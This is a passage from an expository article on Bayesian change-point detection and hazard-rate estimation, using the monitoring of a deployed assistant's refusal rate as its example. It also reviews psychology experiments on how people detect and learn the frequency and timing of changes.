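where $A$ is the alarm threshold expressed as odds. The false-alarm column relies on a different argument. As long as nothing changes, the odds divided by $h$ grow by about one per answer on average, so they need on average at least about $19/h$ answers to reach the alarm level.

A tenfold error therefore changes the delay by less than an hour and a half and the frequency of false alarms by about a factor of ten. An assumed hazard that is too low does relatively little harm here, but one that is too high can multiply the false alarms while saving little time.

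When hazards are as small as those in the table, the threshold $A$ and the hazard $h$ affect the alarm almost entirely through their ratio, $A/h$. A monitor whose assumed hazard is ten times too high therefore behaves almost correctly if its threshold is 190 to 1 (a probability of 99.5%) instead of 19 to 1. A provider can correct for a wrong hazard without knowing the right one by adjusting the threshold until false alarms on unchanged systems are rare enough. This works only while the hazard is constant and far below the information per observation.

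The estimated delays are probably too long for a monitor that knows both refusal rates. *Quickest Change Detection* reports simulations of a jump of one standard deviation with a hazard of 0.01. The average delay was 6.9 observations at the lowest threshold, where Tartakovsky's leading term gives 11.7, and 27.6 at the highest, where it gives 31.6. The leading term is too high by four to five observations at all five thresholds. This nearly constant excess suggests that the differences between the table's rows are more reliable than the delays themselves.

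### When the prior stops mattering

Shiryaev's optimality proof covers independent observations and a constant hazard. In 2005, Alexander Tartakovsky and Venugopal Veeravalli extended the theory to observations that depend on one another and to many other priors on the time of the change. The later proof by Tartakovsky needs weaker conditions. Its main result concerns the limit in which the allowed probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm before the change shrinks to zero. The shortest achievable average delay then approaches

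$$\frac{|\log\alpha|}{I+\mu},\qquad \mu=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{|\log P(\text{no change in the first } n \text{ steps})|}{n}$$

Here $I$ is the long-run information per observation, and $\mu$ describes how quickly the prior probability of a very long wait declines.

For a constant hazard, $\mu=|\log(1-h)|$, which is close to $h$ when $h$ is small. With $q$ = 0.1, the two-phase gaps of the previous section have the same average length as gaps under a constant hazard of 0.05. But their hazard climbs towards 0.1, so their $\mu$ is 0.105 rather than 0.051. In this limit, the delay depends only on the hazard at very long run lengths, not on the low hazard just after a change.

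If the hazard falls towards zero as a run gets longer, $\mu$ is zero and the prior has a heavy tail. A model that its provider has stopped maintaining might have a hazard like this, since each month without a change makes another change less likely. *An Asymptotic Theory of Joint Sequential Changepoint Detection and Identification* (2021) gives a discrete Weibull distribution with a shape parameter below one as a typical example.

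The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure ignores the prior and treats all possible change times as equally likely. Tartakovsky shows that it is optimal in the limit when the prior has a heavy tail, but not when $\mu$ is positive. *Asymptotically Optimal Quickest Change Detection In Multistream Data* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for monitors that watch several streams at once.

To first order, ignoring the prior multiplies the delay by $(I+\mu)/I$. In the refusal example, this factor is 4.3 with a hazard rate of 1/19. Tartakovsky thinks the true loss is smaller, because the standard bound on the procedure's false alarms is probably loose. With a hazard rate of one in a million, the factor is 1.00006.

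The hazard still matters when changes are rare. A small $\mu$ means only that the shape of the prior's tail hardly affects the speed of detection. A monitor still needs $|\log h|$ nats of evidence to overcome the low prior probability of a change. The limit formula drops this term because $|\log\alpha|$ eventually becomes much larger. Tartakovsky therefore requires $|\log h|$ to be small relative to $|\log\alpha|$ when the hazard shrinks along with $\alpha$. With a hazard of one in a million, making $|\log h|$ a tenth of $|\log\alpha|$ would take a false-alarm probability of $10^{-60}$.

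At a practical setting of $\alpha$ = 1%, the limit formula gives a delay of about 280 answers for the jump from 2% to 5%, the same as the lower limit quoted earlier. Accounting for the low prior probability raises the delay to about 1,130 answers. The 280 answers are a valid minimum, but a monitor that runs for months and must keep false alarms that rare will probably take several times as long to detect the jump.

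### Learning the hazard by counting changes

If the hazard is unknown, a detector can estimate it from the data. Suppose first that the change points are visible. After $n$ steps with $a$ changes, and with every hazard from 0 to 1 equally plausible at the start, the probability of a change at the next step is

$$\frac{a+1}{n+2}$$

This is the formula used earlier to forecast refusals, applied to changes instead. Statisticians call the model Beta–Bernoulli because it has a Beta prior on the hazard rate and a yes-or-no (Bernoulli) outcome at each step.

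The change points are hidden, so the count is uncertain too. Wilson and colleagues' method therefore keeps a probability for every combination of run length and number of changes so far. At each step, either the run continues and its length grows by one, or a change occurs, which resets the run length to zero and adds one to the count. The formula above gives the hazard for each combination, so combinations with many changes have a high hazard. New data raise the probability of the combinations that predict them well. *BONE* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024), a framework that classifies methods for learning from changing data, puts methods that track both run length and number of changes in a separate category from those that track run length alone.

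This works best when the stream contains many changes. A laboratory sequence with a change every 19 observations contains more than ten changes in a few hundred observations. The estimate improves far more slowly when a monitored assistant rarely changes. After $n$ answers without a change, the estimated hazard is $1/(n+2)$, so the expected gap between changes is about as long as the monitor has been running. After one day without a change, the estimate is one change per day. At 100 answers an hour, the estimate takes almost 14 months without a change to fall to one in a million, and until then the monitor is more prone to false alarms than it should be.

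An informative prior avoids the high early estimates. A Beta(1, 999,999) prior starts the estimated hazard rate at one in a million, but a single early change doubles it, so the estimate still depends heavily on the prior. Pooling data from many systems helps more if they share a hazard rate. The 37 suspected changes in Chauvin and colleagues' audit would be enough to estimate a shared rate to within about 16%. An error of that size changes the detection delay in the refusal example by about nine answers, which is negligible.

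Another option is to run several detectors in parallel, each with a different fixed hazard, and weight them by how well they predict the data. Duran-Martin and colleagues describe methods like this, in which each "expert" uses one setting from a list. The weights also move slowly when changes are rare. After 30,000 answers without a change, or 12.5 days, the weight of a detector with a hazard of 1/10,000 has fallen by at most a factor of about 20 relative to one with a hazard near zero.

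### Hazards that themselves change

Estimating the hazard rate from a single count assumes that the rate is constant. But a provider might leave a model unchanged for six months and then change it every few days before a launch. An estimate based on the whole period would be too high for the quiet months and too low for the weeks before the launch.

Wilson and colleagues handle this with a hierarchy of change points. The data's parameters jump from time to time, with a probability set by a hazard rate. That hazard rate can also jump, with a probability set by a second hazard rate, and more levels can be added. After a few changes in quick succession, the model can infer that the first hazard rate has risen. They report that their approach identified change points in both artificial and real data with complex hazard rates.

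However, the hazard rate in the hierarchy can't depend on run length. The rate is constant between jumps, so the model can represent clusters of changes, but not a hazard that rises after each update because the provider must build and test the next one before shipping it.

Radillo and colleagues dropped a different assumption, that the parameters after a change do not depend on those before it. This assumption can't hold when a system moves among a few fixed states. If an assistant has only a normal state with 2% refusals and a faulty state with 5%, a change from the normal state always leads to the faulty one. Older data remain useful after a change because they show which state the system just left.

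The method of Radillo and colleagues therefore does without run lengths and keeps a probability for each combination of current state and number of changes. For two states with equal switching rates, an update works as follows:

1. For each combination, compute the switching probability from its count of changes, using the Beta–Bernoulli formula.
2. Move that share of its probability to the other state and add one to the count. Leave the rest where it is.
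3. Multiply each result by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescale so that everything sums to one.

This also reduces storage, because the number of combinations grows in proportion to the number of observations, whereas in Wilson and colleagues' method it grows with the square. Without pruning, a year of 100 answers an hour would produce under two million combinations for two states, compared with about 380 billion pairs of run length and count. Radillo and colleagues also derived an approximation that tracks a few summary values instead of every count. It can estimate the state and the most likely switching rate when the observations are not too noisy.

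With a high switching rate, the detector stays uncertain however much data it sees. Suppose the share of requests the assistant leaves unanswered switches between 2% and 5%, with a probability of 1/19 per response. Even after an endless run of answered requests, the probability of the faulty 5% state settles at 43%. With a switching probability of one in a million, it settles at about 0.003%. Radillo and colleagues note that learning the rate matters most when a single observation isn't enough to identify the state, as is the case here.

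They also cover unequal switching rates, which require a separate count for each direction. Deployed systems may well need this, because a faulty update may be rare and short-lived, as when Anthropic removed its system-prompt line after four days. A single hazard rate would then be too high for the normal state and too low for the faulty one. But the method requires a list of possible states, and an update can give a model a refusal rate it has never had before.

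### Learning when the next change will come

A detector that is to use timing needs a hazard for every run length. Agudelo-España and colleagues turn such a hazard function into a forecast. If the current run length is $r$, the probability that the next change comes in exactly $m$ steps is

$$H(r+m)\prod_{j=1}^{m-1}\bigl[1-H(r+j)\bigr]$$

which is the probability of getting through the first $m-1$ steps without a change and then having one. The run length is uncertain, so the method averages this expression over all run lengths, weighted by their current probabilities. Take the provider from the opening section that updates its model after one, two or three weeks with equal probability. If one week has passed without an update, the next comes after one more week with probability 1/2 and after two more with probability (1 − 1/2) × 1, also 1/2.

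Agudelo-España and colleagues learn the hazard function from past sequences with labelled change points. The maximum-likelihood estimate of each gap length's probability is its share of the recorded gaps between changes. If 3 of 40 gaps lasted 14 days, a 14-day gap gets a probability of 3/40. This is reasonable for sleep recordings and other data with many labelled segments, but risky when changes are rare. Any gap length missing from the records gets a probability of zero, so the detector can never detect a change after a gap of that length, however strong the evidence. The method also allows a prior that gives every length some probability, which avoids this problem.

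The amount of computation also limits the choice of time step. When the model of the observations may depend on a segment's total length, the number of operations per update grows with the cube of the longest gap allowed, measured in time steps. For gaps of up to 10,000 hours, hourly steps would require on the order of a trillion operations per update, and daily steps about 70 million.

### Letting the data raise the hazard

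Some methods let the hazard respond to the latest data instead of the count or timing of past changes. *Adaptive-Hazard Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Text Streams* (2026) raises the hazard when the word frequencies in new documents move away from those in a recent window. One coefficient controls how strongly the hazard responds. Setting it to zero gives a constant hazard, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of adaptation.

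The tests used artificial streams of documents with an abrupt change, a gradual change, a weak drift in vocabulary, very short documents, noisy vocabulary or no change at all. The detector declared a change when the most probable run length grew long enough and then fell below a set value. A larger coefficient made the detector more sensitive to gradual and weak drift but increased false alarms on short documents. The final setting was a compromise, and the right value depends on the length of the documents and how much harm a false alarm does.

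A plausible explanation for the false alarms is that the detector in effect uses the same evidence twice. A short document can have unusual word frequencies by chance, which makes it improbable under the current run. That improbability already counts as evidence of a change, but the adaptive hazard also raises the prior probability of a change because of the same words. A hazard that rises around an announced release avoids this because the announcement is separate from the data.

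One test used real text: weekly word counts from 5,262 titles and abstracts in computational linguistics, posted between January 2023 and December 2024. Neither the adaptive nor the constant version of the detector flagged a change. The data has no marked change points, so the test can't show whether both versions were correct or both missed a change.

The adaptive detector needed little computation because it kept fewer than 4.4 run lengths on average and never more than 15. Its pruning rule always keeps the newest run and the most probable one, which partly addresses the risk of deleting a new run as soon as it appears. But this rule protects a new run only until the next observation. If the hazard rate is far below the pruning threshold, as it would be for an assistant that changes once in a million answers, the detector may then delete the run before enough evidence for it has built up.

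## Experiments on whether people track how often changes happen

People in change-detection experiments also don't know the hazard rate. The experimenter usually tells them that the source of the data will change from time to time, but not how often. To predict well, they have to judge both the current state of the source and how quickly old observations go out of date.

Steyvers and Brown (2005), in *Prediction and Change Detection*, asked people to predict the next item in a sequence whose underlying rates jumped at random moments. Some people saw too many changes and relied on too few recent observations, which made their predictions too variable. Others saw too few changes and missed short-term trends. Steyvers and Brown described this difference with one number per person, "twitchiness", which measures how readily that person sees changes in a random sequence. A twitchy person resembles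 a Bayesian detector that assumes too high a hazard rate.

That experiment shows that people differ from one another. To test whether the same person adjusts to different rates of change, an experiment has to vary the rate.

### A ceiling on accumulated evidence

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, ran two such experiments. In the first, 48 people saw two triangles on a screen. On each trial a star appeared, and they had to say which triangle it came from. Stars near either edge of the screen were stronger evidence than stars near the middle. The source switched between the triangles with a hazard rate that was constant within a block of trials and ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across blocks. Participants did not know the hazard rates or when they would change.

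Glaze and colleagues derived the best strategy for this task. Let $L_n$ be the logarithm of the odds that the left triangle is the source after star number $n$, and let $\text{LLR}_n$ be the evidence from that star alone. Then

$$L_n=\psi(L_{n-1},H)+\text{LLR}_n$$

$$\psi(L,H)=L+\log\!\left[\tfrac{1-H}{H}+e^{-L}\right]-\log\!\left[\tfrac{1-H}{H}+e^{L}\right]$$

The function $\psi$ discounts the old belief because the source may have switched since the last star. If the old odds were 55 to 1 in favour of the left triangle ($L = 4$) and the hazard rate is 0.1, the discounted value is 2.05, or odds of about 8 to 1.

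The discount depends on how strong the belief is. When $L$ is close to zero, $\psi$ is about $(1-2H)L$, so at a hazard of 0.05, about 90% of a weak belief carries over to the next trial. When $L$ is large, $\psi$ levels off at $\log\frac{1-H}{H}$. At the same hazard, the odds carried forward cannot exceed 19 to 1, however many stars have pointed to the left triangle. At a hazard of 0.5, $\psi$ is zero, so earlier evidence has no effect on the current belief.

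This ceiling equals the amount of evidence a detector needs to reach even odds on a change, as calculated earlier. The two match because evidence for a switch has to cancel the belief the observer carried forward. An observer who assumes a very low hazard can therefore become very confident and then needs a lot of evidence to change their mind.

People adjusted to the hazard rate, but not by enough. Glaze and colleagues fitted the formula to each person's choices, with a separate hazard rate for each block, called the subjective hazard rate. Subjective rates rose with the true rates in 47 of the 48 people, but in 46 of those 47 they rose less than the true rates. The median slope was 0.40. People overestimated low rates and underestimated high ones, so their subjective rates lay closer to 0.5.

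If a line with that slope has subjective hazard equal to true hazard at 0.5, a true hazard of 0.05 corresponds to a subjective hazard of 0.32. The ceiling on the odds then falls from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so a single moderately strong star can reverse the person's belief.

Lack of practice does not seem to explain the error. The slope was 0.37 when Glaze and colleagues used only the last 200 trials of each block. An observer who could see the changes and counted them with the Beta–Bernoulli formula would estimate a hazard of 0.054 after ten changes in 200 trials, but participants had a harder task because the changes were hidden. In blocks that began with feedback on every trial, the slope was higher, at 0.56, but still well below one. Glaze and colleagues suggest that people may start out believing that both perfect stability and constant switching are unlikely.

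The adjustment affected accuracy as the theory predicts. When the evidence was weak, people in blocks with high hazard rates were right on 74% of trials just after a change, compared with only 50% in blocks with low hazard rates. On trials without a change, they were right 57% of the time at high rates and 81% at low rates. When the evidence was strong, the hazard rate made almost no difference, just as it has little effect on a detector when a change is large.

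The second experiment used a much shorter time scale. Thirteen people watched moving dots that reversed direction during a trial, then reported the final direction. Reversals averaged 0.1 per second in one session and 2 per second in the other. The median fitted rates were 0.37 and 1.13 per second, so people again overestimated the low rate and underestimated the high one. When the motion was hard to see and the last reversal came less than 0.3 seconds before the end, people in the low-rate session were right only 7% of the time because they were still reporting the old direction. People in the high-rate session were right 40% of the time under the same conditions.

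### Learning rates after a surprise

Other experiments measure the learning rate, which is the fraction of the distance people move an estimate toward each new observation. If someone's estimate is 100, the next number is 140 and the new estimate is 130, the learning rate is 30/40, or 0.75. The best learning rate is high just after a change, when old data are useless, and falls as data from the new source accumulate.

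Nassar and colleagues reported in 2010 that people's learning rates jump after surprising errors. Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, tested the finding on 96 people, who moved a slider continuously while a new observation appeared every 1.5 seconds. In one task, they tracked the position of a hidden person throwing snowballs from where the snowballs landed. In the other, they tracked the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel from whether each spin came up blue or yellow. The hazard rate was 1/10 in the snowball task and 1/20 in the wheel task, except during the few observations after each change, when no new change could occur.

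In the snowball task, the learning rate jumped close to 1 at the first observation after a change and then dropped back. In the wheel task, it rose less steeply and was still above its earlier level eight observations after the change. Both patterns closely matched those of an ideal observer. People had to respond to a build-up of evidence in the wheel task because one yellow result isn't enough to reveal a change, as one snowball far from the others often is.

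Refusals are yes-or-no data, like the colours on the wheel. A person watching an assistant's answers should therefore learn about a new refusal rate gradually, even if they use the evidence well. This is an inference from the form of the data, since Foucault and Meyniel did not test how people monitor AI.

Foucault and Meyniel also did not fit a subjective hazard rate. They calculated learning rates directly from the slider, which avoids assumptions about how people reach their estimates but doesn't show how often people expected changes. Earlier studies compared blocks with many changes to blocks with none and found higher average learning rates in the blocks with many changes. Foucault and Meyniel point out that people could produce this difference by switching between two fixed strategies, so it doesn't show that they respond to individual changes.

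Gallistel and colleagues (2014) had concluded, by contrast, that people revise such estimates only occasionally, rather than a little after every observation. People in their experiment also estimated a hidden proportion, but they left the slider alone for 18.1 observations on average and then moved it in a step. Only 7% of their updates came after a single observation.

The steps may reflect the slider more than how people learn. Foucault and Meyniel rebuilt the interface and estimated that each adjustment took four to five seconds. Adjusting after all 1,000 observations in a session would have taken over an hour, but the sessions averaged 25.6 minutes. In their own task, adjusting took no extra time, and people made an adjustment every 1.4 observations.

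According to the Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) tested this explanation by varying how much effort it took to change an estimate. In one condition the cursor stayed attached to the slider, so changing an estimate took no more effort than keeping it. In another, changing it took more effort. They also told only some participants that the proportion would shift over time. Participants gave the accurate, stepwise estimates found in the earlier work only when they had this information and changing an estimate took more effort. Someone who rarely reports changes may therefore have noticed them earlier but judged that reporting them was not worth the effort.

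### A hundred trials between changes

Changes were less frequent in the experiments in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019). Eleven people, one of them an author, sorted tilted ellipses into two categories, A and B. The categories overlapped in tilt, so it helped to know how common each one currently was. The probability of A was one of five values between 0.2 and 0.8, and it changed every 80 to 120 trials, an average hazard of about 0.01. People learned the true category after every trial but did not know how often the probability would change.

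In one version, participants pressed a key to choose a category. In the other, they set a dividing line between the categories before each ellipse appeared, which let Norton and colleagues see the participants' expectations directly. Participants moved the line in the right direction after a change, but they also kept moving it during stable periods, when chance had produced a few more ellipses of one category than usual.

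A simple running average described this behaviour well. Let $C_t$ be 1 if the latest ellipse belonged to A and 0 otherwise. The estimate of A's probability is then

$$\hat p_{t+1}=\alpha C_t+(1-\alpha)\hat p_t$$

and the person acts on a mixture of this estimate and 50%. The fitted values of $\alpha$ imply a memory of about 4.5 trials, far shorter than the 100 trials between changes. The pull towards 50% partly makes up for such a short memory by damping its fluctuations. People gave the running average a weight of 58% in the version with keys and 74% in the version with a dividing line.

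However, the estimated memory depends on that pull. Without it, the fitted learning rates imply a memory of roughly 25 trials in the version with keys and 11 in the other. Norton and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian detector that allowed for people having wrong beliefs about the gaps between changes. Its fitted values imply that people expected average gaps of about 43 and 58 trials, or a hazard about twice the true one. The running average with the pull fitted better than this detector. A more flexible Bayesian detector, which also allowed for wrong beliefs about the possible probabilities and had its own pull towards 50%, fitted about as well as the running average.

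A memory of 4.5 observations is usable when probabilities range from 20% to 80%, but it would be nearly useless for monitoring an assistant that refuses 2% of requests, because refusals would be 50 answers apart on average. The fitted memory would be a poor setting for a monitor, but people's tendency to react to chance runs during stable periods could matter when they read refusal logs.

### A few simple rules in place of the full detector

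The running average is a delta rule, which moves an estimate by a fixed share of each prediction error, called the learning rate. With a single delta rule, a low learning rate gives steady estimates but adapts slowly after a change, while a high one adapts quickly but follows the noise.

*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* combines a few delta rules, each with its own fixed learning rate. Each rule stands for one run length in the Bayesian detector, and rules for shorter runs have higher learning rates. The weight of each rule depends on the hazard rate and on how well the rule has predicted recent data. The overall prediction is the weighted average of the rules' predictions.

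If two rules with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.9 both estimate 100 and the next number is 140, the slow rule moves to 104 and the fast rule to 136. If the surprise leaves the fast rule with 90% of the weight, the combined estimate is 132.8, which corresponds to a learning rate of 0.82. The overall learning rate jumps even though each rule's own rate stays the same.

This approximation is nearly as accurate as the full detector. In a simulation with yes-or-no data, a version with 18 rules had an average squared error of 0.041, compared with 0.037 for the full detector. Most of the benefit came from adding a second rule. Among the models tested on the 30 people in the number-prediction task described earlier, the three-rule version fitted best, slightly ahead of a single delta rule with a learning rate that adapts to surprise. The data could not have distinguished three rules from four or five.

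The two experiments below show that the fitted hazard rate depends heavily on the model, so it may not be the rate a person assumes.

| Task and true rate of change | Model fitted to people's responses | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number prediction, 0.1 per number | Full Bayesian detector | 0.04 |
| | Three delta rules | 0.12 |
| | Two delta rules | 0.27 |
| | One delta rule with an adaptive learning rate | 0.45 |
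| Moving dots, 0.1 per second | Formula of Glaze and colleagues | 0.37 |
| | Belief that leaks away at a steady rate | 0.79 |
| | Full accumulation up to a fixed limit | 4.4 |

The same 30 people appear to underestimate the hazard rate under one model and to overestimate it more than fourfold under another. This is partly because each model also has a setting for random error in people's responses. Such error accounts for much more of their behaviour in the full detector, where its standard deviation is 20, than in the three-rule model, where it is 7. In the dots task, all three models give rates above the true one, so there is better evidence that people overestimate a low rate than there is for how much they overestimate it.

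A high fitted hazard does not necessarily mean that a person expects frequent changes. Krishnamurthy, Nassar and colleagues (2017) had 29 people predict where along a semicircle the next in a series of lights and sounds would come from. The source jumped with a hazard of 0.15, but a simplified Bayesian detector fit most people's predictions best with a much higher hazard. Someone who thought a jump was 90% likely should point near the middle, since the source could land anywhere, but people did not do this. They seem to have given old observations less weight than the detector would, perhaps to avoid large errors after a jump.

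A good fit also can't show that people compute the probability of every possible run length. The three-rule model keeps only three estimates and their weights, yet it fitted people better than the full detector did. Norton and colleagues also fitted a three-rule model, using a later correction to its equations, and found that their running average with a pull towards 50% fitted better than the three-rule model. Foucault and Meyniel use the ideal observer only as a standard of comparison and don't claim that people follow its calculations. They had earlier trained an artificial neural network with as few as three recurrent units, and it reproduced the same learning-rate adjustments in the wheel task.

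A fitted subjective hazard rate therefore summarises behaviour in one task under one model. For someone designing a monitor, it is poor evidence for a particular rate, but somewhat better evidence for the direction in which people err.

### System neglect

Cade Massey and George Wu (2005) proposed system neglect as a general explanation of when people overreact and when they underreact to signs of change. In their experiments, people judged from a series of coloured balls whether the source of the balls had switched. Massey and Wu found that people pay too much attention to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them, meaning how often it changes and how reliable its signals are. As a result, people react too much when the system is stable and its signals are noisy, and too little when it is unstable and its signals are clear.

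The refusal example shows how neglecting the rate of change produces both errors. In the earlier case with eight refusals in a single hour, the probability that the refusal rate jumped to 5% is 0.9% at a hazard of 1/10,000 per hour and 91% at a hazard of 1/10. Someone who assumes a hazard of 1/100 for every system will put the probability at 47% in both cases, about 50 times too high for the stable system and about half the correct value for the unstable one. Neglecting signal quality causes similar errors, because someone who treats all data as moderately reliable will overreact to noisy data and underreact to clear data.

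Glaze and colleagues found that people overestimated low hazard rates and underestimated high ones, which fits the part of this account about the rate of change. In Norton and colleagues' experiment, people followed chance runs while the probabilities were stable, which also fits. But people in both experiments had to learn the rate from the data, so some of the error may come from learning the rate badly rather than from neglecting it.

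A deployed model is usually stable, judging by Chauvin and colleagues' audit, which suggests about one change per 10,000 hours. Whether its signals are noisy depends on what the observer measures. A single answer is weak evidence about a jump in refusals from 2% to 5%, so someone watching for such a jump is in the stable, noisy setting, where system neglect predicts overreaction. A jump to 50% would be obvious, so the observer would be in a stable setting with clear signals, where the two kinds of neglect have opposite effects and the account makes no firm prediction.

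These comparisons are inferences from experiments with balls, stars and ellipses. The experiments tested human judgement, so the comparisons apply to a developer who reads complaints or chooses a hazard rate by intuition. Software that applies Bayes' rule takes the hazard rate into account, but it will reproduce the developer's mistake if the developer sets the rate too high. Organisations can also react too late, as Anthropic did when it responded slowly to complaints about its routing error.

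### Why laboratory changes are so frequent

Experimenters choose high hazard rates because they need many changes from each participant in about an hour. Foucault and Meyniel's participants saw 1,575 observations, with roughly 75 changes, in just under 40 minutes. Even at an average hazard of 0.01, each 800-trial session in Norton and colleagues' experiment contained only seven or eight changes. At a hazard of 1/10,000 per observation and one observation every 1.5 seconds, changes would come more than four hours apart on average, and collecting 40 of them would take about 170 hours per person.

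Participants also know that changes are coming, and because the rates are high they soon see several, so they have good reason to stay alert. Someone watching a deployed model may go months without seeing one. The lowest hazard in the triangles task was 0.05 per trial. Even if one trial corresponded to an hour of monitoring, we would have to extrapolate far below that hazard to say how much people would overestimate a rate as low as the audit suggests.

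## Experiments on whether people learn when and how changes come

Sources that change equally often on average can still differ in whether they change at nearly regular intervals or at random, and in whether they jump or drift. People in the experiments described so far adjusted to the average rate of change, but not by enough. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues varied the pattern of hidden change points in the sequences people had to follow, to test whether people also adjust to the timing of changes.

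People adjusted even to fine details of the timing. Their behaviour followed the general Bayesian pattern, but the sizes of their adjustments were not optimal. As with the two-phase gaps described earlier, someone who has learned that very short gaps between changes are rare should revise an estimate less after a surprise that comes soon after the last change than after a later one.

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues also found that the data people had seen did not fully determine their responses. The size of the remaining variation depended on the timing of changes, which provided some evidence about how people reach their estimates.

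### Estimates from a few random samples

The variation may arise because people work out the right answer but make an error in reporting it, as when a hand slips on a slider. Psychologists call this output noise. In its simplest form, this noise has the same average size whatever came before, so it can't explain why the variation depends on when changes happen.

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues compared a broad range of models, and those based on sampling described people best. In an earlier version of the work, Prat-Carrabin, Wilson and colleagues, in *Human inference in changing environments*, had already placed the noise inside the inference rather than in the response. A sampling observer does not store a probability for every possible state of the source. It keeps a modest number of guesses instead, and a typical version of the procedure works like this:

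1. Each guess gives a value for the current state of the source and a time since the last change.
2. Before each new observation, some guesses acquire a new change point at random, with the probability that the hazard rate gives for their run length.
3. After the observation, the observer draws a new set of guesses from the old one, favouring those that predicted the observation well. Good guesses get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

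The procedure resembles the random pruning that Fearnhead and Liu use to keep their detector fast, and Prat-Carrabin and colleagues relate their result to this kind of compression.

If people draw only a few samples, the variation in their responses would depend on timing. Suppose an observer holds ten samples and knows the run length. With the two-phase hazard used earlier ($q$ = 0.1), the probability of a change at the next step is 1.8% after a run of three observations and 8.1% after a run of 40. The share of samples that contain the change then has a standard deviation of about 4 and 9 percentage points, respectively. Under a constant hazard of 0.05, it is 7 points at every run length. With 1,000 samples, all these standard deviations would be ten times smaller, so noticeable variation in people's responses points to a modest number of samples.

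Errors also last longer under sampling than under output noise. A slip of the hand affects only one trial, but an observer who has lost every guess containing the true change point keeps making poor estimates until a new guess replaces the wrong ones.

This could make rare changes hard to notice. At a hazard of 0.05, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten guesses adds a change point at a given step. At a hazard of 1/10,000, the chance is 0.1%, so the observer would usually have no guess that includes a change when one happens. The Bayesian detector has the same problem when its pruning threshold is above the hazard rate. Applying this to people who monitor deployed AI is an extrapolation. A person who sees something very surprising may well think of a new explanation because of the surprise rather than by chance.

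A good fit does not prove that people sample, just as the good fit of three delta rules did not prove that people use exactly three. But it does suggest that a hazard rate alone does not fully describe a human observer. Two people who assume the same hazard rate could report a change at different times because they happen to hold different guesses.

### Observers who think a change is due

Marković, Reiter and Kiebel (2019), in *Predicting change*, also studied timing, using a task in which the better of two cards switches back and forth. At any point, one card had an 80% chance of winning 10 cents and otherwise lost 10 cents, while the other had only a 20% chance of winning. From time to time the cards swapped roles, which is called a reversal. Reversals were unannounced, so a loss could mean either bad luck or a reversal.

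The usual model for such a task is a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden state (here, which card is better) switches with the same probability on every trial, so the hazard is constant. A *semi-Markov model* lets the switching probability depend on how long the current state has lasted. In the version that Marković and colleagues used in 2019, the model starts a countdown when each state begins, drawing the number of trials from a distribution of gaps between switches. When the countdown runs out, the state switches and the model draws a new number. An observer can't see the countdown but can infer it from wins and losses and a belief about how long gaps usually last.

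Marković and colleagues described that belief with a negative binomial distribution. The probability that a gap lasts $d$ trials is

$$p(d)=\binom{d+r-2}{d-1}(1-\delta)^{d-1}\delta^{r}$$

With $r=1$, this is the geometric distribution, and $\delta$ is the constant hazard. If $r$ grows while the average gap stays the same, the gaps become more regular. In the most regular case that Marković and colleagues illustrate, the gaps average 20 trials with a standard deviation of about 4.5, compared with about 19.5 for a constant hazard with the same average.

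The table shows what the regular case implies for someone who is sure when the last reversal came and which card was better until now, and who then loses once on that card.

| Trial since the last reversal | Hazard with nearly regular gaps | Probability of a reversal after one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 15 | 6% | 20% |
| 20 | 17% | 45% |
| 25 | 28% | 61% |

With a constant hazard of 5%, the probability of a change after one loss is 17% on every trial. Someone who expects regular gaps between changes will instead ignore an early loss and switch cards quickly after a late one.

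### How many people learned the timing

Marković and colleagues fitted the model to data from 22 people who had played the card game for 160 trials. The better card stayed the same for the first 55 trials, then switched repeatedly at intervals of 15 or 20 trials, and stayed the same for the last 35. The researchers told participants only that the reward probabilities might change. Roughly a quarter of the participants seemed to have learned the timing and used it to anticipate reversals. The others' choices showed no sign of anticipation.

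That experiment gave people little to learn from. It had only a few reversals, and the first gap was about three times as long as the later ones, so anyone who took it as typical would have expected the next reversal far too late. The analysis also described each person by one fixed belief about timing, so it does not show whether people formed that belief during the game or already had it.

Marković, Reiter and Kiebel (2022) addressed both problems in a later experiment, *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes*, in which 74 people played for 1,000 trials. Nearly regular reversals were given to 41 people, and irregular ones with a constant hazard to the other 33, for the first 800 trials. Reversals were 19 trials apart on average in both groups. The groups swapped timing for the last 200 trials.

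Fifty of the participants could also choose a third option, which paid nothing but revealed which card was better on that trial. Someone certain of the better card gives up an average of 6 cents by asking, while someone with no idea gives up nothing, because guessing wins and loses equally often. People should therefore ask more often when they expect a reversal, and these choices provide evidence about their expectations that wins and losses alone would not.

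The 2022 model also learns the timing. It starts with a set of templates, each combining an average gap between reversals with a degree of regularity, and shifts probability towards those that fit the outcomes. Each template uses a series of hidden phases, like the building and testing phases described earlier, instead of a countdown. A reversal can happen only in the last phase.

The model, when fitted to people's choices, classified 11 of the 41 people in the regular group as sensitive to regularity, and one of the 33 in the irregular group. The low count in the irregular group is some reassurance that the method doesn't find regularity in everyone's choices. The 11 people make up 27% of their group, close to the quarter in the earlier experiment, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 42%.

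The simulated learner suggests why so few people showed this sensitivity. It learned the average gap within about 200 trials, or some ten reversals, but needed more than 400 trials to learn that the gaps were regular. A few gaps can give a roughly correct average, but judging regularity means comparing the gaps with one another, which is harder when the timing of each reversal is uncertain. Changes are much rarer in deployment, so twenty gaps could take years.

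This learning speed also casts some doubt on the earlier result. The simulated learner needed more than the 160 trials of the 2019 experiment to learn even the average gap. If people learn no faster, those who seemed to anticipate reversals in 2019 probably expected some regularity from the start.

The two groups in the 2022 experiment did not differ significantly in how often they chose the better card. Among the 45 people who used the third option, those who used it more chose better (a correlation of 0.6), but that may only be because they were told the answer, so it does not show that they knew when to ask.

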